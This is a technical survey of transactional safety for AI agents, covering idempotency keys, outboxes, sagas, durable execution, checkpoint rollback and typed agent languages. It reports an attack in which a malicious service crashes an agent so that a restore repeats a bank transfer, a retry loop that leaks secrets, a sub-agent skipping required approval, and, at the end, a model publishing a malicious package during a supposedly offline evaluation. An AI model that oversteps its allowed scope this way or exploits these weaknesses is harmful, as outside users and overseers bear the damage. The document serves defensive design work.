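| 6 | | commits | 200 |

If the network had lost the request in step 1 instead, the program would have had the same information, and running the function again would have been correct.

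The three databases respond differently when it is unclear whether a commit succeeded. FoundationDB reports that the result is unknown, and its standard loop runs the function again. CockroachDB's Go library does not run the function again, but returns an error marking the outcome as ambiguous to the calling code. In Spanner this is very rare, and Google recommends that the program read the data again to see what is there.

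The program cannot tell from the balance alone whether its deposit went through. A balance of 150 may mean that it did, or that it failed and somebody else deposited 50. The program needs a record that only its own transaction could have written. FoundationDB's guide recommends creating an identifier for the deposit before the transaction starts. The function first looks for a record with that identifier and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it writes the record and the new balance in the same transaction. In the example, the second run would find the first run's record and leave the balance at 150.

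This amounts to an idempotency key that the program checks for itself. It is reliable because the record and the balance are in the same database, so one transaction can save both changes or neither. An email or a card payment happens outside that database, so the program can't commit it in the same step as the record.

### The transactional outbox

A shop that wants to save an order and charge the customer $40 therefore has to do one before the other. If it charges the card first, the transaction that saves the order may abort, and the customer has paid for an order that was not saved. If it commits the order first, the program may crash before it sends the charge, as happened to the Haskell shop that lost its pending payment.

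The usual solution is a transactional outbox, an extra table in the shop's own database where the program writes down the messages it intends to send:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO orders (id, amount, status)
  VALUES (981, 40, 'awaiting payment');
INSERT INTO outbox (key, message, sent)
  VALUES ('charge-981', 'charge card $40', false);
COMMIT;
```

Both rows are ordinary records, so the database saves both or neither. A separate program, the relay, looks for a committed row with `sent` set to false, sends the message to the bank, waits for the bank's answer, and then sets `sent` to true. If the shop's main program crashes after the commit, the relay can still find the row.

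The design closely resembles Gray's log of deferred actions, except that the log is a table the application manages. Gray noted in 1981 that application programmers already did something similar for long tasks. They kept their own record of progress in the database because the system had no facility for it.

The outbox ensures that a committed message is not forgotten, but the relay may send it more than once:

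| Step | Relay | Bank | `sent` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the row `charge-981` | | false |
| 2 | sends the charge | | false |
| 3 | | charges $40 and replies | false |
| 4 | crashes before updating the row | | false |
| 5 | restarts and reads the row again | | false |
| 6 | sends the charge again | | false |

If the relay instead set `sent` to true before sending the charge and crashed between the two steps, it would never send the charge. The relay can't update its table and reach the bank in a single step, so no arrangement of its own steps removes both the risk of sending a message twice and the risk of not sending it.

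The bank can prevent a double charge if it accepts idempotency keys. The relay sends `charge-981` as the key in steps 2 and 6. The bank recognises it the second time, charges nothing and returns the original answer, and the relay sets `sent` to true. The key is the same both times because the program wrote it into the row before the first attempt.

The bank must also keep each key longer than the relay might be down. If it deletes keys after one day and the relay is down for two, it will treat a repeated charge as new. Many receivers don't check keys at all. An ordinary mail server, for example, will deliver both copies of an email to the customer, so the shop has to accept an occasional duplicate.

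Like Haskell's returned actions, the outbox prevents the mistaken launch, at least in a database that checks what the transaction read. But it leaves a delay between the commit and the sending. Suppose the customer cancels order 981 during that delay. The cancelling transaction could delete the row, but the relay may have already read it and started sending the charge to the bank. The shop may then have to refund the charge, unless the relay and the cancelling transaction coordinate, for instance by having the relay mark the row as in progress before sending.

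The bank's answer arrives after the commit, so the shop records it in a second transaction, which changes the status to "paid" or "refused". If the bank refuses the card, a third transaction has to put the jacket back in stock. One purchase therefore takes two or three transactions, and the shop needs a plan for failures partway through.

### Sagas

Gray described such a chain in 1981 with the example of a human travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer. The customer thinks of the trip as a single transaction, but for the airline and the hotel, each booking is a separate transaction that is final once made. If the customer cancels, the travel agent can't abort those bookings and has to cancel them one at a time.

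Holding everything in one long transaction would not work even if the companies agreed to share a database. The system would have to lock the records until the customer decided, which might take days. Gray cites an estimate that deadlocks increase with the square of the number of transactions running at once and the fourth power of their size. Ten times as many simultaneous transactions would therefore cause a hundred times as many deadlocks, and doubling the size of each transaction would cause sixteen times as many. At the time, the largest banks and airlines had only about 100 transactions active at once, each lasting a second or two.

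Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, gave the alternative its name. A saga is a long transaction that the programmer has split into a sequence of short ones, $T_1$ to $T_n$. Each commits separately and releases its locks, so other transactions can run in between. For each step that may need reversing, the programmer also supplies a compensating transaction, $C_1$ for $T_1$ and so on. The system guarantees that one of two things happens. Either the whole sequence runs,

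$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$$

or it stops after some step $j$ and the system compensates for what it has done, starting with the latest step:

$$T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

Garcia-Molina and Salem designed sagas for long transactions that delayed short ones within a database system. Programmers later applied sagas to separate services with their own databases. In the blog post *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*, an engineer uses a trip-booking service as an example and asks whether a user who sees a failure will try again and book everything twice. Such a service can give each request to another company its own idempotency key and send it through an outbox.

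To compensate after a crash, the system must know which steps it has completed. In the design Gray sketched, the system logs the name and details of the compensating transaction for each completed booking, for example "cancel room, booking 5520". If the trip cannot go ahead, the system uses the log to cancel those bookings. Most businesses already have a procedure for cancelling whatever they sell, so Gray did not expect compensating transactions to be a great burden for programmers. He suggested that where no procedure exists, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

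Compensation in a saga differs from undoing a memory transaction because other people have already seen the intermediate state. In a memory transaction, the system can keep other threads away from the changes until the transaction ends. Suppose an account holds 100, a saga adds 50, and another transaction then withdraws 30, which leaves 120. If the saga now fails and the system restores the old value of 100, the balance no longer reflects the withdrawal. The system has to subtract 50 instead, which leaves 70. Gray mentions that one commercial system already relied on additions and subtractions giving the same result in any order, but wrote that nobody knew how widely the technique could be applied.

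Compensation doesn't undo everything. If a saga books the last room in a hotel and cancels it an hour later, the room is free again, but a customer the hotel turned away in the meantime may have gone elsewhere. Gray concedes that such transactions are not strictly atomic, since others can see changes that the system later reverses.

### Putting the irrevocable step in the right place

A saga can go backwards only if it can compensate for every step it has taken, but many tasks include at least one step that has no compensation. Later database research, and much of today's advice on building services, handles such tasks by sorting the steps into three groups and fixing their order.

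A saga begins with compensatable steps, which the system can reverse. It then has at most one pivot, the step that decides the outcome. The saga can still be cancelled with little difficulty before the pivot, which may itself fail. Once the pivot succeeds, it cannot be reversed, and the saga must run to the end. The remaining steps are all retriable, meaning the system can repeat them until they succeed.

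Suppose a customer orders a trip for $600, with a hotel room at $200 and a flight at $400 that the airline won't refund:

| Step | Action | Group | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reserve the hotel room | compensatable | cancel the reservation |
| 2 | have the bank set aside $600 on the customer's card | compensatable | release the money |
| 3 | buy the plane ticket | pivot | none |
| 4 | collect the $600 | retriable | not needed |

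If the bank declines the card in step 2, the travel company cancels the room. If the flight is full in step 3, the company releases the money and cancels the room, and the customer has lost nothing. Once the company has bought the ticket, only step 4 remains, and the bank has already set aside the money. If the bank's computer is down, the company resends the request with the same idempotency key every few minutes until it gets an answer.

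The same four steps could go badly wrong in a different order. If the company bought the ticket first and the bank then declined the card, the company would be left with a $400 ticket that the customer hadn't paid for. A second pivot would cause similar trouble. If the trip also included a non-refundable concert ticket, and the concert sold out just after the company bought the flight, the saga could neither finish nor be undone. To avoid this, the company would have to make one of the two purchases refundable, or decide in advance to provide the trip without the concert if it sold out.

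The dangerous case is a pivot with an unknown outcome. Suppose the airline doesn't answer the request in step 3. If the company assumes failure, it cancels the room and releases the money, but may still own the ticket. If it assumes success, it may charge the customer for a flight it never booked. It has to find out whether the flight was booked before it does either. If the airline accepts idempotency keys, the company can send the same request again. Otherwise, it has to search the airline's records for the booking or ask a person to call.

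The pivot resembles the moment a memory transaction becomes irrevocable, because in both cases anything that might force a rollback has to happen beforehand. But an STM system enforces its guarantee with locks and a token that it controls, whereas the travel company depends on the bank. Step 4 is retriable only because the bank has set the money aside, which it does only for a limited time. If the company can't reach the bank until after the hold has expired, and the customer has emptied the account by then, retrying won't collect the $600.

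## When do agents repeat a call, and what do their frameworks promise?

When the travel company's software resends a request to the bank, the second request is identical to the first because the same lines of code produce both. An agent's requests come from a language model, which writes each one from scratch. The second request may be worded differently, and the model may write it when the text it is working from contains no record of the first. Agents therefore repeat calls for more reasons than ordinary programs do, and a safeguard that looks for identical requests can miss the repeat.

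### Five ways to repeat or waste a call

Each cause below has a rough counterpart in STM, although the matches are again an inference.

| What happens | Nearest event in STM | What serves as the log |
|---|---|---|
| A call succeeds, the network loses the reply, and the agent calls again | none, since an STM system always knows whether a transaction committed | the outside service's own records |
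| The agent's program crashes and its framework runs it again | re-execution after an abort | a history or checkpoint on disk |
| The model sees an error and makes a new plan | `orElse`, which tries a second action if the first calls `retry` | the conversation so far |
| Several plans run in parallel and the agent keeps one | `orElse`, which keeps the writes of one branch only | a separate record for each plan, if the framework keeps one |
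| A user rewinds the agent to an earlier point | an abort that a person requests | the checkpoint the user chose |

Discarding an STM log discards the transaction's writes, but the agent's records in the last column mostly describe calls that have already taken effect. If a framework discards the record of a payment, the payment still exists, but the agent no longer has a record of it.

The conversation is an especially poor log of past calls. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for the tools that companies offer to agents, lists timeouts, ambiguous results and truncated context as reasons a model may retry a call. A model's context is the text it can use at one time. When a conversation grows too long for it, the software has to drop or shorten part of the text. If it drops the line that recorded a payment, the invoice looks unpaid and the model may pay it again.

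Parallel plans waste calls even when every call succeeds. Some agents save time by exploring several plans at once, or by starting a later step before an earlier one has finished. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that such plans make real tool calls, so the losing plans leave their effects behind. For example, if one plan books a hotel in Lyon and another books one in Turin, the room in Lyon is still booked after the agent chooses Turin. An idempotency key can't help, because the two bookings are different requests, not duplicates.

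### An invoice paid twice

Suppose an agent has to pay invoice 7731, for $400, to a supplier called Acme:

| Step | Agent | Payment service | Acme has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads the invoice and finds it unpaid | | $0 |
| 2 | requests a payment of $400 with the memo "Invoice 7731" | | $0 |
| 3 | | pays and replies, but the network loses the reply | $400 |
| 4 | gets a timeout error | | $400 |
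| 5 | requests the payment again | | $400 |
| 6 | | pays again | $800 |

In step 5, the agent mistakenly treats the missing reply as a failed payment. It could have asked the service whether invoice 7731 was already paid. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests how much such a check helps, using simulated tools and a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task the agent records an invoice, and in the other it sets up a customer's account and sends exactly one welcome message. The simulator injects timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts at three rates, with 25 runs for each combination of task, rate and method.

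At the highest rate, where a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the agent sent it, the agent that retried without checking duplicated an effect in 76% of the invoice runs and 72% of the customer runs. Checking before each retry cut both figures to 20%. At the lowest rate, it cut them from 32% and 20% to zero. The unchecked agent had instructions to retry directly and leave out idempotency keys, so these figures measure how often that policy duplicates effects, not how often an agent would adopt it on its own.

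The invoice runs also show that a test can easily miss duplicates. At the highest rate, the agent that retried blindly still completed 96% of the tasks because the right record existed at the end, even though three-quarters of the runs had written something twice.

Checking can still lead to a duplicate payment if the service answers "unpaid" from a copy of its data that has not yet received the first payment. The check therefore needs a third possible result, "unknown", after which the software waits and asks again. In a separate comparison on the customer task, an agent that checked and never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried if necessary. The first produced duplicates in about 20% of runs and finished about 80% of the tasks, compared with 28% and 72% for the second. Each retry can repair a real failure, but the reply to it can also be lost.

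### When the model rewords the request

Suppose the software between the agent and the payment service computes an idempotency key from the contents of the request and adds it to the request. If the agent sends exactly the same request in step 5, the key matches, so Acme has only $400.

But the model writes the request again from scratch, and this time the memo is "Payment for invoice #7731". The payee and amount are the same, but the new memo changes the key, so the service treats the request as new and pays another $400. The wrapper in *Verified Tool Calls* also derives its keys from the contents, but its own retries are safe because it resends the stored request under the stored key. A duplicate payment could still happen if the wrapper stops retrying and reports a failure, and the model then issues a new call with different wording.

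Programmers can't reliably prevent this by making the model less random. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ACRFence* that rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's text from one run to the next even at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always chooses its most probable next word.

The key could instead cover only the fields that identify the action. *Agent-First Tool API* describes a design in which each tool lists those fields, and a call that repeats a key within 24 hours gets the saved result of the first call. If the payment tool lists only the invoice number, changing the memo doesn't change the key. But if the tool listed the payee and the amount, and Acme sent two separate invoices for $400 on the same day, the agent would get the first receipt twice and the second invoice would stay unpaid.

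### Temporal's recorded history

Durable execution tools aim to help long-running programs survive crashes by saving their progress. Vanlightly (2025), in a series on the theory of durable execution, describes it as recovery through re-execution, which separates the code that decides what to do next from the side effects. The decision code must be deterministic, meaning that it makes the same decisions again given the same inputs, and the side effects must tolerate duplicates.

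Temporal is one of these tools. A programmer writes the deciding code as a workflow and puts each outside action into an activity, which the workflow calls. In simplified form, the invoice agent might look like this:

```
def handle_invoice(invoice):              # workflow
    plan = run_activity(ask_model, invoice)
    if plan.action == "pay":
        receipt = run_activity(pay, plan.payee, plan.amount)
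        run_activity(email_supplier, receipt)
```

Temporal records the result of each activity in an event history. Suppose the machine crashes just after Temporal records the receipt. Another machine runs `handle_invoice` from the top, but it reads the plan and the receipt from the history instead of calling the model and paying again. The first activity it performs is sending the email.

The model call has to be an activity too. Temporal's *ai reference architecture* puts every model call, tool call and database read into activities. If the workflow called the model directly, a replay might get the answer "ask the manager first" where the original run got "pay". Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* explains that the system compares the steps the code requests during a replay with those in the history, and cannot continue if they differ. The model may still choose a different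 path in every new run, as long as a replay of the same run reuses its recorded choices (Temporal, 2025).

### How close is this to Haskell's separation?

Temporal's workflows and activities resemble Haskell's `STM` and `IO`. In both systems, code that may run again must not perform input or output itself. But an STM system discards its log before the second run and reads memory afresh, while Temporal keeps its log and feeds the old values back in, because the second run must agree with actions that have already happened.

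Unlike an `STM` action, a workflow can therefore reserve an item, learn which warehouse has it, and use the answer to decide what to do next. But each activity takes effect as soon as it runs, so if a later step fails, the reservation stands until the programmer's own code cancels it. Replay also doesn't update outdated information. If an activity read a stock level of 12 before a crash, the replayed workflow continues with 12, even if other customers have since bought the last item.

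Haskell's compiler enforces its separation, while Temporal relies largely on programmers. Temporal's TypeScript version runs workflows in a sandbox that replaces many sources of randomness with repeatable versions, but the Go and Java versions have no such sandbox, according to Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes*. In those languages, a programmer could presumably call the payment service directly from a workflow, and every replay would pay Acme again. The replay check might not detect this, because a direct call adds nothing to the history for a later run to be compared against. A Clojure function has the same weakness if its author leaves out `io!`.

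The check can also stop a workflow that makes no outside calls. If a programmer releases a new version of `handle_invoice` while older runs are still waiting, the new code may request steps that differ from those in the old history. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* recommends tests that replay old histories against the new code.

### The gap between the action and its record

Replay doesn't repeat a recorded payment, but an activity may finish without Temporal recording its result. Temporal's *Activity Definition* gives the example of a payment that goes through just before the machine running it crashes. The history has no result for that activity, so Temporal runs it again and may charge the customer twice. The relay in the outbox example had the same problem when it crashed between sending a charge and marking it as sent.

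Temporal lets an activity contain any code and recommends, but doesn't require, that it be idempotent. By default, it sets no limit on retries. According to Temporal's *What is idempotency?*, a programmer can limit an ordinary activity to one attempt, which guarantees that it runs at most once, but it may never run. For the invoice, the programmer must choose between risking paying Acme twice and risking not paying at all.

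Google's developer guide *Durable AI agent with Gemini and Temporal* promises that after a crash "no tool calls are incorrectly repeated". Temporal promises less. The guide's promise holds for calls whose completion Temporal had recorded in its history, but not for a call that succeeded just before the crash and had not yet been recorded.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets developers using its durable execution tools choose whether a step interrupted by a crash runs again or raises an error, according to its *Idempotency and retries*. By default, the system starts to record that a step has begun but runs the step without waiting for that record to reach storage. If a crash interrupts the step, the system runs it again. In the other mode, the system waits until the record is stored before running the step. If it finds after a crash that a step began but has no result, it raises an error instead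 of running the step again. AWS recommends this mode for charging cards and sending text messages.

The programmer also has to turn off the separate retry setting, which would otherwise start a new attempt. Even with both settings in place, a crash after the record but before the charge leaves the customer uncharged, so one warning on the page is too optimistic in saying that the step runs exactly once. The program gets an error indicating that something is unresolved, and someone still has to ask the bank.

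The default mode is also safe for payments if the bank accepts idempotency keys and the key survives the crash. AWS advises programmers to create the key in its own recorded step and pass it to the payment step. If code outside a step generates a random key, a replay generates a different one and the bank treats the request as a new payment. With a recorded key, the software also doesn't depend on the model writing the same request twice.

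### LangGraph runs the step again from the top

In LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, a programmer builds an agent as a graph of steps called nodes. A node can pause for a person's approval by calling the function `interrupt`. When the person answers, LangGraph runs the node again from its first line, and this time `interrupt` returns the answer.

Suppose a node emails Acme that a payment is on its way, asks a manager to approve the payment, and then pays. Acme gets one email before the manager sees the request and another after the manager answers, even if the manager rejects it. LangChain therefore advises programmers to put actions like the email after the pause or in a separate node, and to make anything before the pause idempotent.

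Repeated questions make this worse. Suppose a node loops until it gets a valid cost code, sending the manager a reminder and then pausing for an answer each time. The manager gives two invalid answers and then a valid one. Each answer restarts the node from the beginning, which resends all the earlier reminders, so the manager gets nine reminders instead of three. LangChain warns against writing loops like this.

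A restarted node can also match an approval to the wrong question. LangGraph stores the answers to a node's questions in order and matches them to the questions by position. For example, a manager might approve a $400 payment to Acme. If the list of invoices has changed order when the node restarts, its first question may be about a $9,000 payment to another supplier, and the manager's "yes" will be applied to that payment. The documentation therefore tells programmers to keep the questions in the same order.

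Pauses may last for days, and LangChain advises programmers to read prices, stock levels and policies again before acting on an approval. An STM system does a similar check automatically when it validates a log. In LangGraph the programmer has to write the check, and the price can still change between the check and the purchase.

To avoid repeating finished work, a programmer can wrap each action in a task. LangGraph saves the task's result and reuses it when the node restarts. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a task that started but did not finish runs again, so a payment task, like a Temporal activity, can pay twice if a crash comes after the payment but before the task finishes. A setting controls when LangGraph saves results. The safest mode saves them before the next step starts. A faster mode saves them while the next step runs, so a crash can occasionally lose them. The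 fastest saves nothing until the whole run ends or pauses, so after a crash the framework may have no record of a payment the agent made.

Temporal and LangGraph can also work together. Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, a pre-release feature, requires the programmer to declare whether each LangGraph node and task is an activity or deterministic workflow code.

### What a checkpoint restores

Many agent frameworks and coding assistants let a user go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. Zheng and colleagues mention LangGraph, Google's ADK (a toolkit for building agents) and the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code. Going back restores what the framework saved, such as the conversation, but does not undo changes on another company's computer, as Google's ADK documentation warns. If a coding agent publishes a faulty package and the user then rewinds to before it did so, the agent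 has no record of publishing it, but people can still download the package.

Researchers can restore everything only if they control the whole environment. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark that tests how agents recover from errors, returns an agent to the moment just after a mistake. It does this from a checkpoint that contains the state of the simulated environment and the history the agent has seen. Before the agent may act, the software compares tool outputs, database values and other data with the saved ones. Even in this benchmark, replaying a finished run is a separate operation that can give a different result, for example if a command depends on the network.

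In practice, an agent restored to a checkpoint usually repeats the calls it made after that checkpoint. *Durable Execution in LangGraph*, a personal blog post by Vadim, quotes the LangGraph documentation as stating that every node after the chosen checkpoint runs again, including model calls and requests to outside services. A user who deliberately goes back to an earlier checkpoint therefore can't rely on the saved task results that protect an interrupted run.

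Zheng and colleagues tested the consequence with a simulated bank. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a unique reference number and sends the money with it. The bank will reject any second transfer with the same reference. Then the agent contacts a service that Bob controls, which returns a malformed receipt that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from just before the transfer, and the restored agent sends the money again with a new reference. The bank accepts the transfer, so Bob has $1,000 and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers.

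This happened in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The experiment used Claude Code running a single model, Qwen3-32B, so it is weak evidence of how often other agents would do the same. The bank's safeguard failed because the agent chose the reference after the checkpoint, so the restore erased it. If software had chosen the reference beforehand, as AWS recommends for keys, it would still have been available after the restore.

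As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose keeping irreversible calls in a record that a restore doesn't erase. When a restored agent makes a call, a second language model compares it with that record. If the call means the same thing as an earlier one, the system returns the old result without contacting the bank again. If the meaning differs, for example because the recipient has changed, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. This would catch a repeated call with a reworded memo, but the second model could misjudge a call, and they had not built the system when they published the design.

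A restore can also undo too much. A survey of user-reported problems describes an undo in Cursor that reverted the work of unrelated agents. An STM abort avoids this because the transaction's log contains only its own writes.

### The labels on tools

A framework could retry more safely if it knew which tools are dangerous to call twice. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's author label a tool as read-only. If the tool does change something, the author can label whether the change may be destructive and whether repeating a call has any further effect. Without labels, a client should assume that the tool may make destructive changes.

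The protocol's designers warn clients not to base decisions on these hints unless they trust the server. A payment tool's developer can wrongly label it idempotent, by mistake or on purpose, and the client can check the label only by repeating a payment. Even a correct label can mislead, because the definition covers only repeated calls with the same arguments. A tool that ignores an exact repeat of the Acme payment request is correctly labeled, but it may still pay again if the model rewords the memo.

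### Reported duplicates, and research on rollback

Zheng and colleagues looked for problems of this kind in 12 agent frameworks and list at least 45 reports, many of them from users on forums and issue trackers. The clearest cases of repeated real actions are emails that CrewAI sent again and repeated charges in n8n, a tool for automating tasks. The list gives a count and a short description for each framework, but not the sums involved or the number of people affected. It also includes other kinds of problems, such as a LiveKit report about duplicate requests to the model and the extra cost of running it. In the n8n discussion that Zheng and colleagues cite, the repeated charges are attributed to repeated deliveries of an incoming message, which can cause a double charge even when no language model is involved.

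Researchers have paid much less attention to reversing an agent's actions than to improving its memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, although some of the survey's searches specifically targeted rollback.

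The number 27 is approximate. A second person independently labelled 236 of the works, and the two labellers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as involving rollback. The count also combines three abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues believe the last is rarer than the total suggests. None of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much information it loses, or what resources it requires.

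## Can types keep irrevocable calls out of an agent's retryable plans?

Under Model Context Protocol, a framework has to decide whether to trust the label a tool's author wrote. Haskell programmers don't have this problem with transactions, because the compiler rejects any `IO` action inside one. Agent designers could apply the same rule to retryable plans, and it works well on a small example. Several recent systems come close to this, although they mostly use types to stop agents from leaking data or exceeding their permissions, rather than to make plans safe to retry.

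### One type for plans and another for actions

A direct copy of Haskell's rule needs two types. A `Plan a` is a plan that software may abandon and run again, and a `World a` is an action on the outside world. In both, `a` is the type of the result. A single function, `commit`, turns a plan into an action, as `atomically` does in Haskell. The tools of the agent that pays invoice 7731 could then have these types:

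```
readInvoice :: InvoiceNumber -> Plan Invoice
askModel    :: Invoice -> Plan Bool
requestFor  :: Invoice -> PaymentRequest
pay         :: PaymentRequest -> World Receipt
email       :: Receipt -> World ()
commit      :: Plan a -> World a
```

A plan may read the invoice and ask the model whether to pay it, because repeating these steps changes nothing outside the plan, though every model call costs money and may return a different answer. `requestFor` is an ordinary calculation that fills in the payee, the amount and the invoice number.

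Suppose the model first writes a plan that pays directly:

```
settle :: Plan Receipt
settle = do
  invoice <- readInvoice 7731
  pay (requestFor invoice)
```

The compiler rejects the last line, which has type `World Receipt`, because every line of this do-block must be a `Plan`. It accepts a version that returns the request without acting on it:

```
settle :: Plan (Maybe PaymentRequest)
settle = do
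  invoice  <- readInvoice 7731
  approved <- askModel invoice
  return (if approved then Just (requestFor invoice)
                      else Nothing)
```

`Maybe` means that the result may be empty. The software around the agent runs `commit settle` and, if it gets a request, passes it to `pay`. If the program crashes while the model is deciding, or the model drops the plan and starts again, nobody has paid anything. The rule also works for parallel plans. If one plan returns a request for a hotel in Lyon and another returns one for a hotel in Turin, the agent sends only the request it chooses.

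This plan returns data, whereas the Haskell missile program returned an action. A manager can read a payment request before approving it, and a program can store it in an outbox table. Haskell has no ordinary way to do either with an `IO` action. The payment still needs an idempotency key, because the reply to `pay` can get lost after the commit, but the invoice number can serve as that key. The types don't make `commit` check that the invoice is still unpaid.

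A compiler can only check a program that exists before it runs. Most agents choose one tool call at a time, so the first call takes effect before the agent chooses the second. Several typed systems therefore ask the model for a short program and check all of it before running it.

### Models that write typed programs

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ELBA, the system closest to Haskell's rule, which is written in Haskell. The programmer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt and a list of permitted operations, and the surrounding code determines the type of the result. ELBA prompts the model for a Haskell program, checks it against that type, and runs it only if it passes. Otherwise ELBA returns the type error to the model, which tries again. These retries are harmless because the rejected programs never run.

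In the paper's main example, an agent compiles a bibliography in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The programmer defines a type called `BibIO` with operations to search DBLP, fetch an entry and append a fetched entry to a file. A program that uses Haskell's general `writeFile` has type `IO`, so ELBA rejects it. Compiling the model's code as Safe Haskell, a subset of the language without functions such as `unsafePerformIO`, prevents the code from using those functions to bypass the type restriction. A program can start further agents, but the same type restricts them, so a `BibIO` program can't start an agent that uses `IO`.

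A program of type `BibIO` still isn't always safe to retry. If it appended an entry and then crashed, running it again could add the same entry twice, because the type limits which effects a program has but not how often they happen. A programmer could presumably define `Plan` in ELBA by leaving out the append operation, but the paper tests the system on data origin, file access and the flow of secrets, not on re-execution.

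Retries do matter to the guarantee in another way, because according to Zhou and colleagues it covers the whole system only if the code that handles retries is also in the typed language. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes what can go wrong otherwise. CaMeL, an earlier defence, has a model write a program and tracks which of the program's values are secret. But the tracking runs inside an ordinary Python loop that it does not cover, and the loop can run the program again after a check has blocked it. Whether a run gets blocked can depend on a secret, so each run can reveal one bit. An attacker who adapts the program from run to run could extract a four-digit code in about 14 runs. Similarly, extra runs of a Haskell transaction are invisible only if nothing from a discarded run gets out.

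Garby and colleagues' own language attaches a label to every value while the program runs, instead of using types. They use Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, to prove that the labels control where secrets can flow.

ZIO could not stop a transaction from calling `println` because Scala's types did not track effects. An experimental Scala 3 feature called capture checking now tracks them by recording in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. A capability is a value that gives access to something like a file or the network. A function of type `String ->{f} Unit` can use the file `f`, while one of type `String -> Unit` can use no capabilities. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built on this feature that compiles the agent's code in a safe mode that excludes type casts and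 the global print functions. A transaction library that accepted only functions without capabilities would presumably reject the hidden `println` that ZIO lets through.

TACIT provides the best evidence that models can work under such a compiler. On a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote typed Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. At most 8% of their programs needed another attempt at compiling. But the types in this test were not designed to show which calls are safe to repeat. In the signatures that Odersky and colleagues print, the method that searches for flights and the one that cancels a reservation differ only in name, arguments and result.

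Two systems draw the same line between calculation and action for other reasons. *Quasar* (2025) separates a program's internal code from its external calls, such as sending an email, partly so that it can run independent calls in parallel. *Oracular Programming* (2025) requires the code that sets out an agent's possible choices to be free of side effects, so that it always produces the same tree of choices. Anything less predictable, such as a call to a theorem prover with a time limit, must go through an operation called `Compute`. *Oracular Programming*'s reason is closer to Temporal's reason for separating workflows from activities than to Haskell's.

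### ETAS separates asking from acting

ETAS is a new language for agents. Its compiler checks which operations an agent may request and in what order. The main example of Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, is an agent that proposes a change to a code repository, which a person must approve. With a payment in place of the code change, it looks roughly like this:

```
spec ApprovedPay = Approval.request >> Payment.send;

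flow settle(r: PaymentRequest) -> unit
    ![Approval.request, Payment.send] ~ ApprovedPay {
  if perform Approval.request(r) {
    perform Payment.send(r);
  }
}

let DryRun = handler { Payment.send(r) => { resume; } };
```

The first line is a rule that an approval request must come before any payment. The list after the exclamation mark gives the operations that `settle` may pass on to its caller. The `if` is necessary because the rule only requires asking for approval, and the manager may say no.

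`perform Payment.send(r)` only requests the payment. The system first checks the request against the rule. If the surrounding code has installed a handler for payments, the handler then answers the request. `DryRun`, for example, lets the program continue without sending any money. If there is no handler, the request goes to the host, the software that connects the program to the outside world. The host checks that this payment is permitted and then carries it out, which ETAS calls a commit.

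A handled payment never reaches the host, but it stays in the record of requests. The compiler therefore rejects a preview that skips the approval, even though the preview would pay nobody. Without this check, a programmer could test the plan with `DryRun` and discover that it pays without approval only after removing the handler. The record also covers agents that call other agents. The paper cites a bug report about Goose, an open-source agent, in which a sub-agent ran a sensitive tool without the approval that its parent session required.

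To check the rule, the compiler works out every sequence of requests the program could make. If $g$ is an approval request, $p$ is a payment request and $1$ is the empty sequence, then `settle` can produce

$$g;(1 \sqcup p)$$

and the rule permits

$$1 \sqcup g;(g \sqcup p)^{*}$$

The semicolon means "followed by", $\sqcup$ means "or", and the star means "any number of times". The compiler accepts `settle` because the rule permits every sequence it can produce. It rejects a program if all of the program's sequences break the rule. If only some do, it leaves a monitor in the program that checks each request as it comes.

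The sequence $gpp$, one approval and two payments, also satisfies the rule. In ETAS a rule can allow, forbid or order operations, or combine such conditions, but it can't count. If a sequence with one payment satisfies a rule, so does the same sequence with that payment repeated. An agent that pays Acme, loses the reply and pays again would therefore pass. The host could catch the repeat, because its permission check can use the arguments and the history of the run, but after a crash this would work only if the history had survived.

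An ETAS commit also covers much less than a transaction's. The host carries out one operation and the program continues, so if a later step fails, the payment stands. To get something like `Plan`, a programmer could write a handler that puts each payment request in an outbox and lets the program continue. That works for an operation that returns nothing, but if the program expects a receipt, the handler has no receipt to return.

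Tan and colleagues prove five theorems about a simplified version of the language. Two show that a well-typed program keeps its types as it runs and never gets stuck. The other three show that the host carries out only operations in the declared list, that every run satisfies its ordering rule, and that a handler can't erase a request from the record. The theorems assume complete mediation, meaning that every outside effect goes through the host's checks and that the host reports everything it does.

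A dry run protects the outside world only if the handler intercepts every call, and that assumption can fail. The paper mentions an evaluation in which Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos 5 that it was working in an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package that affected outside users.

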